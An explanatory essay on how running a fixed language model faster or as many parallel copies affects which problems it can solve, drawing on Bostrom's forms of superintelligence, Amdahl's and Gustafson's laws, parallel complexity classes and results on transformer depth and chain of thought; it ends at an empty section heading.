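# Which Problems Faster or More Numerous Copies of a Fixed AI Model Can Solve

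## Speed, number and quality: what each changes

A company can put more computing power behind a trained AI model without altering it by running many copies at once or by running a single copy faster. Suppose the model spends an hour on a mathematical proof and gets it wrong. A thousand copies working for an hour each might find a correct proof, and so might one copy running a thousand times faster. Some problems can be solved either way, some in only one of these ways, and some need a better model. This distinction matters because forecasts of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy or the pace of science as much as the industrial revolution did) differ on whether it will come through speed, numbers or better models.

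### A fixed model and its chain of tokens

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken* that ordinary use of the model no longer updates them. A fixed model is a trained model whose weights do not change while it works on a problem. It may still read documents, run programs and keep notes. A copy is one running instance of the model. Each copy has its own context, which is the text it works from and consists of the instructions, any documents, and whatever the copy has written so far. Because the weights do not change, a copy can keep what it finds out only in its context or its notes.

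The model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A small program, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next moves after a refund request: look up the order (probability 64%), escalate the case (20%), ask a clarifying question (14%) or deny the request (2%). A decoder that always takes the most likely token would make a thousand copies under identical conditions all look up the order. With a decoder that draws at random, about 360 of them would do something else. Unless someone gives them different instructions or material, copies of a fixed model differ largely because of these random draws, which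 all start from the same probabilities.

This loop makes a single copy's reasoning a chain of dependent steps. The model cannot compute the next token until the decoder has chosen the previous one, so n tokens take n sequential steps, and Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, stresses that this holds however much parallel hardware is available. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) deliberately lengthens this chain, because each later step can use what the earlier ones wrote. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a measure of how much step-by-step computation a network can do between one readable token and the next, and any longer computation has to pass through the written text.

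Two techniques partly avoid generating text one token at a time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which saves time when the two mostly agree. Diffusion language models fill in several blanks per pass, in no fixed order, but according to Jin their quality tends to fall short of ordinary models' unless they take many passes.

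### Three levers

Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, compares intelligence to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. For an AI model, the corresponding improvements are in serial speed, the number of copies, and quality.

Serial speed is how many dependent steps one copy completes per unit of time. Increasing it makes each step happen sooner but doesn't change the step itself. A copy that runs a thousand times faster for an hour produces what the ordinary copy would have produced in a thousand hours, or about six weeks. So the question about the faster copy and the failed proof is whether the present model would solve the problem if left alone with it for six weeks. It might, but it might also keep repeating the same attempts or run out of memory. The stored record of earlier tokens grows with every new one, and Jin notes that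 in long runs it takes up most of the chip's memory.

Adding copies lets more steps happen at once. It doesn't make any single step faster, and the copies have to divide the work and combine the results.

Quality is how good each step is, including which ideas the model can produce at all. A fixed model's quality doesn't change, but a faster copy can seem to have higher quality when there is a deadline. For example, a chess program that examines more positions in its allotted time plays better moves, even if it judges each position no better than before.

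### Bostrom's three forms and the twenty poodles

The threefold distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a speed superintelligence as a system that has the same abilities as a human mind but is several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a simulated human brain on fast hardware, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times human speed. The outside world would seem so slow to such a mind that, by Bostrom's reckoning, a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet (a little over one hour from table height).

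Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. He explicitly excludes parallel hardware, because one mind running on many processors is a faster mind, not a collective. The same is true of one copy of a language model running on several chips. He says collectives do best on problems that divide easily into parts that their members can solve in parallel and verify independently, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain.

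Bostrom illustrates the power of numbers with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with a million times the real Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. This reasoning does not apply well to copies of a fixed model, because MegaEarth's geniuses come from variation among seven quadrillion different people, while running a thousand copies only samples the same model a thousand times.

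Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". His main evidence that quality is distinct from speed and number comes from animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, and ants have large, well-organised societies, yet none of them has complex structured language or much ability to plan far ahead. This is suggestive, but nobody has been able to test whether an elephant's brain would gain these abilities if it ran a thousand times faster. Bostrom expects any loosely organised collective to fail at some problems that have many interlocking parts and no intermediate results that anyone could verify separately, though he concedes that we cannot clearly see which problems these are. He leaves open whether speed alone might solve them.

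An old objection is that enough speed or repetition amounts to quality. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and by a widely accepted thesis it can carry out any computation. A patient person with enough scrap paper can follow the same rules by hand. On this view, a person who thought fast enough could do anything a superintelligence can.

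Bostrom had played with this idea years earlier in *Genius dogs* (1997), a mailing-list post that proposed training twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. Bostrom then proposed copying their brains into a computer and running them at enormous speed. Because the dogs would get bored and make mistakes at different times, each step would use the output that most of the twenty gave. The system could perform feats of genius, but only if someone had written a program for genius on the tape.

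The objection fails because of that proviso. It assumes that a working method is already on the tape, but somebody still has to find one. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that speeding up a mind increases only how many problems it solves in a given time, and that an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". The intelligence in the poodle scheme is at a higher level than the dogs. Bostrom answers similarly in the 2014 book that a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to operate a Turing machine, but presumably could not come up with general relativity.

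Trying every possible output is hopeless even for short texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> continuations of just twenty tokens. A thousandfold increase in speed or copies is like reducing that number to 10<sup>91</sup>. Repetition can substitute for quality only if the model is already likely enough to produce the right answer. If one attempt in a thousand contains the idea that a proof needs, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including it at least once. If only one in a trillion does, the chance is about one in a billion. In either case, somebody still has to recognise the good attempt among the bad ones.

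### Work and depth

How much extra copies can help with a task depends on which steps need the results of others. A graph can show these dependencies, with a dot for each step and an arrow from it to every step that uses its result. Jin gives the example of finding the distance between two points. Step 1 is to read the coordinates from the question, step 2 is to recall the distance formula, and step 3 is to put the coordinates into the formula. Two copies could do steps 1 and 2 at the same time, but step 3 has to wait for both.

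*Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* (Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun, 2019) defines the work of such a graph as the total number of steps, here three, and its depth as the length of the longest chain in which each step must wait for the one before, here two. A language model ordinarily goes through all three steps in order, so some of the waiting comes only from writing left to right. Jin trained models to mark the parts of an answer that do not depend on each other, and built software that generates those parts simultaneously. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the models answered 1.21 to 1.93 times as fast on average, with changes in quality between +2.2% and −7.1%. At best, then, the method saved a little under half of the time. Jin did not work out how much further it could go.

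Suppose a larger project consists of 100 one-hour steps. Eighty are independent of every other step. The other twenty form a chain, which can run alongside the eighty. The work is 100 hours and the depth is 20 hours.

| Copies and speed | Hours to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 copy at normal speed | 100 |
| 2 copies at normal speed | 50 |
| 5 copies at normal speed | 20 |
| 1,000 copies at normal speed | 20 |
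| 1 copy at ten times the speed | 10 |
| 5 copies at ten times the speed | 2 |

With five copies, one takes the chain and the other four do twenty independent steps each, and everybody finishes at hour 20. The sixth copy has nothing useful to do, and neither does the thousandth. One copy at ten times the speed beats them all. (Amdahl's law is the best-known formula for this kind of ceiling.) Blelloch and colleagues give the general rule for work W, depth D and P processors, where T is the time to finish:

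$$\max\left(\frac{W}{P},\, D\right) \le T \le \frac{W}{P} + D$$

The upper limit assumes a greedy schedule, defined in Princeton University's *parallel schedules* as one in which a step starts as soon as it is ready and a processor is free. A greedy schedule can still put the steps in a poor order. If the five copies do the eighty independent steps first, they need 16 hours for those and then 20 more for the chain, during which four copies are idle.

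The example overstates the benefit of more copies in some ways. It leaves out the work of explaining the job to each copy and fitting the pieces together, and it assumes that somebody has the graph before the work begins, which is rarely true of research. It can also understate the benefit, because depth depends on the method as well as the problem. Adding up 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions, each of which needs the previous result. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes the same number of additions but only ten rounds. A problem is inherently serial when nobody knows of a method that makes its depth small with a feasible amount of work, or expects one to exist. Otherwise, a long chain may only mean that nobody has yet found a better method, and finding one depends on quality.

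In theory, speed seems more useful than number. A copy that runs ten times faster can do the jobs of ten ordinary copies one after another, but the reverse is not always true. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups of people benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, though Grace argues that one fast system could also try different approaches at different times. In practice, any hardware can generate only so many tokens per second from one copy, whereas adding another copy requires only more hardware.

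The gain from speed is also limited. If five of the twenty hours in the chain are spent waiting for a laboratory instrument, the project takes at least five hours however fast the model runs.

For any given problem, the evidence has to answer five questions:

1. Does the problem divide into parts? A long proof may split into lemmas that separate copies can attempt, if someone can see in advance which lemmas it needs.
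2. Must the steps wait for each other? Where they must, extra copies soon run out of things to do, and speed still helps.
3. Can anyone check an answer? A program can verify a formal proof, so one success among a thousand attempts is enough. A thousand business strategies come with no such test.
4. Does the outside world impose waiting? For a proof it hardly does. A drug trial has to wait for the patients.
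5. Can the model produce the needed step at all? If its chance of doing so is practically nil, neither a thousand copies nor a thousandfold speed-up will rescue the proof.

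## Complexity theory: which computations can be divided

Computer scientists were studying how much extra processors can help long before language models existed. Their results apply to copies of a model if each copy counts as one processor, though this comparison slightly overstates what the copies can do. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes an idealised machine whose processors all read and write a common memory with almost no overhead, whereas copies of a language model must use tokens to read each other's text.

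### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued that machines with many processors would disappoint their builders. About 40% of the instructions executed in ordinary production programs managed data, which apparently had to be done in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. This overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Amdahl also estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance.

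The 1967 paper contains no equations, but others soon turned its argument into a formula. Take a task that one copy finishes in one unit of time. A share s of it has to run in sequence, and the rest, p = 1 − s, divides perfectly among N copies. Then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + p/N}$$

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 95 hours of the work can be divided among copies while the other 5 cannot. A hundred copies finish the divisible part in 57 minutes and the whole job in 5.95 hours, about 17 times as fast as one copy. Adding another nine hundred copies saves only 51 more minutes, bringing the total to 5.1 hours and the speedup to 19.6. The job always takes at least five hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 20 however many copies are used.

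The same arithmetic applies to a faster copy when part of the calendar time is spent waiting for the outside world. If a chemistry project takes 100 days and 30 of them are spent waiting for test results, a copy ten times faster finishes in 37 days and a copy a thousand times faster in just over 30. No copy, however fast, can speed up the project by more than a factor of about 3.3. Sometimes a laboratory can run the tests side by side, which shortens the wait. But when each test depends on the result of the last, neither faster copies nor more copies will shorten it.

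If a job involves no waiting, running each copy faster also shortens the sequential part. A thousand copies that each run ten times faster finish the 100-hour job in about half an hour. Amdahl made the same point about hardware, arguing that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports speedups of 1,021 for stresses in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow. The sequential share of these programs was 0.4% to 0.8%, and Amdahl's formula limits such programs to a speedup of about 110 to 200. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA report, describes newspaper stories suggesting that Sandia had disproved Amdahl's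 law.

It had not. Amdahl's formula holds the problem fixed, and Gustafson's point was that outside academic research hardly anyone does that. People with more processors choose a finer grid or simulate more moments in time, so that the run takes about as long as before and the problem grows. Loading the program and reading the input take roughly the same time as ever, while the divisible part expands. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine, then

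$$\text{scaled speedup} = N - (N-1)\,s'$$

With a sequential share of 5% and a thousand processors, this gives a speedup of 950, where Amdahl's formula gave 19.6. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* traces the apparent conflict to a change of definition, since the 5% is now a share of the running time on a thousand processors, and Amdahl's 5% was a share of the running time on one. A job that takes an hour on a thousand processors, including three sequential minutes, would take 950 hours on one processor. The three minutes would then be 0.0053% of the total, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives 950.

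Which formula applies depends on the task. A mathematician who needs one particular lemma has a fixed problem, while a company that wants to check as much software as possible for security holes can give each additional copy more code to check. But enlarging some problems also adds steps that must be done in sequence. A finer simulation of a fluid, for example, usually needs shorter time steps, and therefore more of them, and each has to wait for the one before.

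### Brent's bound

Both formulas assume that one part of a task can be divided among any number of copies and the rest cannot be divided at all. Most tasks do not split this cleanly, and for them limits based on work W and depth D are more useful. P processors take at least the larger of W/P and D, and with a greedy schedule they take at most W/P + D. Lecture notes from San José State University trace the upper limit to a theorem that Brent published in 1974.

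The proof sorts the rounds of a computation into full rounds, in which every copy has something to do, and slack rounds, in which at least one is idle. Each full round completes P steps, so there are at most W/P of them. In a slack round the copies carry out every step that is ready, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. Each slack round therefore shortens that chain by one step, so there are at most D of them.

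Here are the limits for a task of a million steps whose longest chain is a thousand steps:

| Copies | Rounds at least | Rounds at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Dividing the work by the depth gives roughly the number of copies worth having, here a thousand. An MIT course on software performance shows that when P is well below that number, a greedy schedule makes P copies nearly P times as fast as one. It also proves that a greedy schedule never takes more than twice as long as the best possible schedule.

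### Problems that divide well

Complexity theorists study how work and depth grow with problem size, n. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. For an input of a million items, log n (base 2) is about 20 and its square is about 400. NC stands for "Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger.

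Sorting is in NC, though the obvious parallel method is too slow to show this. In that method, each processor sorts a pile of items, and the processors then merge the piles in pairs. One processor does the last merge and has to go through the entire list. For a thousand items, that takes about a thousand steps, however many processors there are.

Greenlaw and colleagues describe a method that avoids merging. For a thousand items it uses a million processors, one for every ordered pair.

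1. Each processor compares the two items of its pair and writes down 1 if the first is larger, and otherwise 0.
2. For each item, a thousand processors add up its ones in pairs, which takes ten rounds and gives the number of smaller items.
3. Every item moves to the place that this number gives it.

In the list 7, 2, 9, 4, the number 7 is larger than two others, 2 and 4, so it belongs in third place. The parallel method takes about twelve steps, while one processor with a good sorting method would need some 10,000 comparisons. The parallel method is therefore several hundred times faster, but it does about 200 times as much work.

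The work of multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) divides even more naturally. Each entry in the result is found by multiplying a row of the first table by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the products. No entry in the result depends on another. For tables of a thousand rows and columns, a billion processors could do all the multiplications in one step and the additions in ten rounds.

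A billion multiplications is far more than necessary. OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that the work of the best method grows as n to the power 9/4, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls this a central mystery of algorithms since the late 1960s. The result concerns only the work; the depth was already tiny.

### Circuits and Rule 110

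Evaluating a circuit looks just as simple. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each turn one or two bits into another bit. AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is, and NOT swaps 0 and 1. With inputs A = 1 and B = 0, gate 1 computes A AND B and gives 0. Gate 2 applies NOT to that and gives 1. Gate 3 computes gate 2 AND A and gives 1, and gate 4 applies NOT to that and gives 0. Each gate after the first needs the previous gate's output. A reader can simplify a circuit this small and skip some gates, but nobody knows how to do that for every circuit of a million gates.

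A general method for dividing the evaluation of circuits would apply to every computation in P, because each one can be written out as a circuit. Ladner proved this in 1975 by laying out a Turing machine's whole history as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The content of a square depends only on that square and its two neighbours a moment earlier, so a small cluster of gates can compute it. Repeating the cluster across the grid produces a circuit whose output is the machine's answer.

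A problem in P is P-complete if a highly parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. Ladner proved that circuit evaluation is P-complete. If any P-complete problem turned out to be in NC, all of P would be in NC, because one could quickly translate any problem in P into that one and quickly solve it. Greenlaw and colleagues compare this to having an interpreter that could run any program in a highly parallel way.

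Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, which extends this line of argument to machine learning, use a still simpler example. Rule 110 acts on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. In the next row, a cell is 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour was 1, except that it becomes 0 if the cell and both of its neighbours were 1. A single 1 at the right-hand edge develops like this:

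```
000001
000011
000111
001101
011111
110001
```

Separate processors can update all the cells in a row of Rule 110 at once, but they need that row's values to compute the next row. Despite its simplicity, Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, and a general method for computing a distant row without working through the rows before it would provide a similar shortcut for every computation in P.

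Even when each row is defined by the one before it, a computer can sometimes skip rows. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours in the previous row differ. The value of a cell 1,024 rows later depends in the same way on just two cells, 1,024 places to its left and right. The same holds for every power of two, so a computer can cover a million rows in at most twenty jumps. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 110.

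Copies can speed up even an inherently serial problem. Computing one cell a thousand rows down under Rule 110 requires three cells in the row above it, five in the row above that, and so on back to 1,999 in the first computed row. The total is exactly a million updates, spread over a thousand rows that must be computed in order, the same figures as in the table for Brent's bound. A thousand processors therefore help a great deal, but a million are hardly better than ten thousand.

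### An unproved assumption

All this depends on the assumption that NC and P are different. Greenlaw and colleagues say they know of no problem that has been proved inherently sequential, and nobody appears to have settled the question since. The evidence for the assumption is mainly failed attempts to show that NC and P are equal, some of which are informative.

The best known methods for speeding up arbitrary programs give limited speedups and require a great many processors. One method reduces T steps to about the square root of T by computing in advance what the machine would do over a long stretch of steps from every possible state, then looking up the results. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, it needs a thousand steps and more than 2<sup>1000</sup> processors, a number with about 300 digits. In the mid-1990s, practical compilers that rewrote ordinary programs for parallel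 machines usually sped them up by a factor of 5 to 10, and in rare cases by 50.

There is also a proof that one natural approach to evaluating circuits with very little memory cannot work. The approach stores some gate values, discards others and recomputes them when needed. Theorists model it as a game in which a pebble on a gate stands for a stored value. For some circuits of n gates, every way of playing the game needs at least about n/log n pebbles. If P equalled NC, a computer could evaluate any circuit using memory of only a fixed power of log n, which is far less when n is large. The proof rules out a broad family of methods, including essentially every one that Greenlaw and colleagues knew of, but another kind of method might still exist.

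### One fast copy against many ordinary ones

The asymmetry between speed and numbers does not depend on such an assumption. Suppose k copies each take one step per second. A single copy running k times faster can take one step for each of them in turn, every second. After an hour, it has done everything the k copies would have done, including reading their messages to one another. It needs enough memory to hold k contexts, though, and on real hardware switching between them takes time.

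Greenlaw and colleagues state the general consequence as an inequality:

$$\frac{\text{best sequential time}}{\text{number of processors}} \le \text{parallel time}$$

A thousand processors can be at most a thousand times faster than the best sequential method. Otherwise, one processor could carry out their steps in turn and beat that method.

In the other direction, suppose a thousand steps take one second each, and each needs the result of the one before. Only one step is ready at a time, so the chain takes at least a thousand seconds however many copies work on it. A single copy running k times faster finishes in 1,000/k seconds.

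One way for copies to get around this is to guess. If the first half of the chain can end in only four ways, four copies can start on the second half, one from each ending, while a fifth works through the first half. When the fifth finishes, they keep the version that started from the right ending, and the job takes half as long. Greenlaw and colleagues use this idea to explain why machines that carry very little information from step to step are easy to parallelize. But if the halfway result is a string of 100 bits, covering every outcome takes 2<sup>100</sup> copies. Liu and colleagues note that the number of random guesses needed also grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove theorems that hold only if a famous conjecture is true. This works because the conjecture has only two possible outcomes, and most mathematicians have a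 strong opinion about which is right.

### Search divides perfectly and still defeats copies

Other problems are hard even though their steps hardly depend on one another. In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". Checking one assignment is quick and doesn't depend on checking any other, so a thousand copies can each check a thousandth of the possible assignments and finish a thousand times sooner than one copy.

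The trouble is that every added variable doubles the list. Suppose one processor can try every candidate for 40 variables in an hour:

| Resources | Variables within reach in an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 processor | 40 |
| 1,000 processors, or 1 that is 1,000 times faster | 50 |
| 1,000,000 processors, or 1,000 that are each 1,000 times faster | 60 |

A thousand is about 2<sup>10</sup>, so a thousandfold increase in either speed or numbers lets an exhaustive search cover ten more variables. With a hundred variables, the thousand processors would need about 128 billion years. The gain is smaller when each element has more than two options. The same increase lets the search cover three more digits of a numerical code, or less than one more token of text.

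A better method can help far more than adding processors. If someone finds a way to rule out candidates so that the number to try doubles only with every two variables added, one processor can solve problems with 80 variables in an hour instead of 40. Doing that with the old method would take about a trillion processors.

Greenlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with two companies that design an imaginary product, the bandersnatch, from a specification of n = 15,000 words. One company has an algorithm that takes about n³ steps and finishes in a month. The other tries all 2<sup>n/150</sup> possible designs, which takes 10<sup>16</sup> years at a million designs per second. A thousand times as many computers would cut that to 10<sup>13</sup> years.

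### Do these theorems limit AI?

Some writers have concluded that complexity theory rules out very powerful AI. Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, then by Naam's reckoning an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, replies that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent.

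Gwern objects more generally that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and few jobs require exact answers or worst-case guarantees. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, is a standard example of an intractable problem, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Go is also extremely hard in theory, yet programs play it far better than any human. People can also make a problem easier by changing it, as when they put barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can work there.

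Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same workarounds exist for inherently serial problems. An approximate parallel answer may be good enough, or the hard cases may be rare in practice. Finding the largest flow through a network of pipes is P-complete in general, but Greenlaw and colleagues list a highly parallel method for networks whose pipes all have a capacity of 0 or 1.

Another example is a host who goes down a list of names and invites each person unless they have quarrelled with somebody already invited. Working out the resulting guest list is P-complete, because whether the last person is invited may depend on everyone before them. Greenlaw and colleagues show that even estimating the guest list's length is hard to parallelize. But if the host will accept any group of people who get along, as long as nobody else could be added to it, the problem is in NC, because the names no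 longer have to be considered in a fixed order.

Hardness assumptions can also be wrong. For years theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that a Claude model discovered, and OpenAI published its own refutation the same month. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that these results lowered his confidence that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, from 97% to 95%. The two companies then proved a related hardness conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and he raised it to 96%. The belief that NC differs from P rests on evidence similar to that for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it could also be wrong.

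A surprise of that kind might change nothing in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate that OpenAI's algorithm starts to beat trying every candidate only on inputs with at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which no computer could store. A proof that NC equals P could likewise yield algorithms that need n<sup>100</sup> processors.

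Gwern succeeds in showing that no limit on AI follows directly from complexity classes, and says that anyone who wants to establish one needs a much more detailed analysis. But most of the escape routes in the essay are better methods, and somebody has to find them. Running a fixed model faster or in more copies supplies only the most basic one, extra computation, which in a blind search buys ten elements for each factor of a thousand. Encryption closes several of the other routes, because its designers pick hard cases on purpose and an almost correct key opens nothing. (Even there, Gwern points out, spies often steal the key or tamper with the computer in the post.)

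Ten extra elements may still matter a lot to somebody with a rival. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating with a leading program's rating in 2016. The difference implies that the program would win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

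## Theory of language models: one pass, many passes and long reasoning

Theorists have applied the same ideas of depth and circuits to the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Their results concern how many dependent steps a copy can take before it writes a token, and how much it gains by writing more tokens.

### One pass through the layers

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token in the context, combines each list with information from earlier tokens (a step called attention), and passes the updated lists to the next layer. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a score for each possible next token.

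A longer text gives each layer more positions to handle, but the layer handles them all at once, and the number of layers stays the same. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model with 96 layers can process a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 steps, one per layer. Writing a text of that length takes one pass per token, or 3,145,728 steps in total.

Each layer consists of many smaller operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* gives upper bounds on depth, the number of operations that must run one after another, for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest model, one pass over T tokens has a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> T. This bound is 11,522 for a text of 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for a text 128 times as long, an increase of about 1%. The logarithm appears because attention adds up T numbers, and adding them in pairs takes log<sub>2</sub>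 T rounds.

Theorists remove the logarithm by allowing gates with any number of inputs. TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve with such gates, including majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC<sup>0</sup>. They assume the model stores each intermediate number in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens.

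The assumption about precision matters little. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, reached the same limit for precision far beyond anything practical. The limit is tighter if precision does not grow with the length of the text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that one pass then lies in AC<sup>0</sup>, which has no majority gates. Circuits of that kind cannot tell which of two symbols is more common in a long enough text. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), both limits hold even if the network's width grows polynomially with the length of the text.

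Theorists believe, but have not proved, that TC<sup>0</sup> excludes many problems, including circuit evaluation and many kinds of planning. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 survey, still describes the larger classes as "believed to be" more powerful.

### Copies that vote

Suppose a thousand copies each answer a yes-or-no question in one pass, and the most common answer wins. The combined circuit is a thousand shallow circuits side by side, with their outputs feeding one majority gate. It is a thousand times wider than a single copy's circuit and one gate deeper, so it is still in TC<sup>0</sup>. The same is true for any polynomial number of copies.

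Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to a network problem in *Let Me Think!*. The input is a network of points and lines in two separate pieces. A starting point is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the model has to say which. They assume that TC<sup>0</sup> does not contain every problem that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. Under this assumption, a single chain of thought of polynomial length can always find the answer by working outwards from the starting point. But if each chain is limited to a constant length, a majority vote over any polynomial number of them is barely more accurate than a coin toss on large networks.

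They also studied a simplified model in which each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. If the network consists of two separate paths of length 100, a chain of 49 look-ups is right exactly half the time, and a chain of 99 is always right. Taking a vote among many chains of 49 look-ups does no better than chance.

Letting the copies talk to each other helps only if the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure with a fixed number of stages remains shallow, even if each stage reads the earlier stages' output. When copies write long chains of thought before voting, the depth comes from the chains. One copy that writes 10,000 tokens is 10,000 passes deep, and using a thousand such copies adds only the depth of the vote.

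### What writing adds

Each token the model writes enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so the computation can continue for another full pass using a result from the top layer.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many reasoning tokens it writes. For an input of length n, writing on the order of log n tokens helps only slightly. With about n tokens, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine for n steps. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, the model simulates a Turing machine, one step per token, using attention to look up what the machine last wrote on a given square of its tape. Li and colleagues similarly proved that T written tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit of T gates.

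These results show what long chains can do, but not whether shorter chains could do the same. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that some problems do require longer chains. For example, chains of about n<sup>1.01</sup> tokens can solve some problems that chains of about n tokens cannot. Unlike most results in this area, this one needs no unproven assumption, because it builds on a 1965 theorem that computers with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. It compares one chain with a longer one and does not cover many chains run at once.

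### Five books on a shelf

A shelf holds five books, A to E, and each instruction in a list swaps the books in two positions. The task is to give the final order.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | D E C B A |

In symbols, q<sub>i</sub> = δ(q<sub>i−1</sub>, σ<sub>i</sub>), where q<sub>i</sub> is the order after i swaps, σ<sub>i</sub> is the i-th instruction and δ is the rule for applying it. A model that writes down each order needs only the previous order and one instruction to work out the next, so it can handle any list that fits in its context. If the model has to answer at once, it must combine all n instructions in one pass, which theorists believe is impossible for long lists.

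Some sequences of updates are easier. If every instruction were to flip a light switch, their order would not matter, so the model could count the flips and check whether the number is odd. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists such shortcuts as one reason transformers succeed despite being poor at tracking states.

Copies can share the work on the bookshelf if they exchange results. Any two consecutive instructions are equivalent to a single rearrangement, whatever order the books start in. The copies can therefore combine 1,024 swaps pair by pair in ten rounds, just as they could add 1,024 numbers.

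He and colleagues trained small transformers on a close relative of the bookshelf, with 60 possible states instead of 120. Models that wrote down every intermediate state were always right, for up to 128 updates. Replacing the written states with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give (1.7%). Models trained to answer without writing intermediate states kept track of about 8 updates with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

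### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

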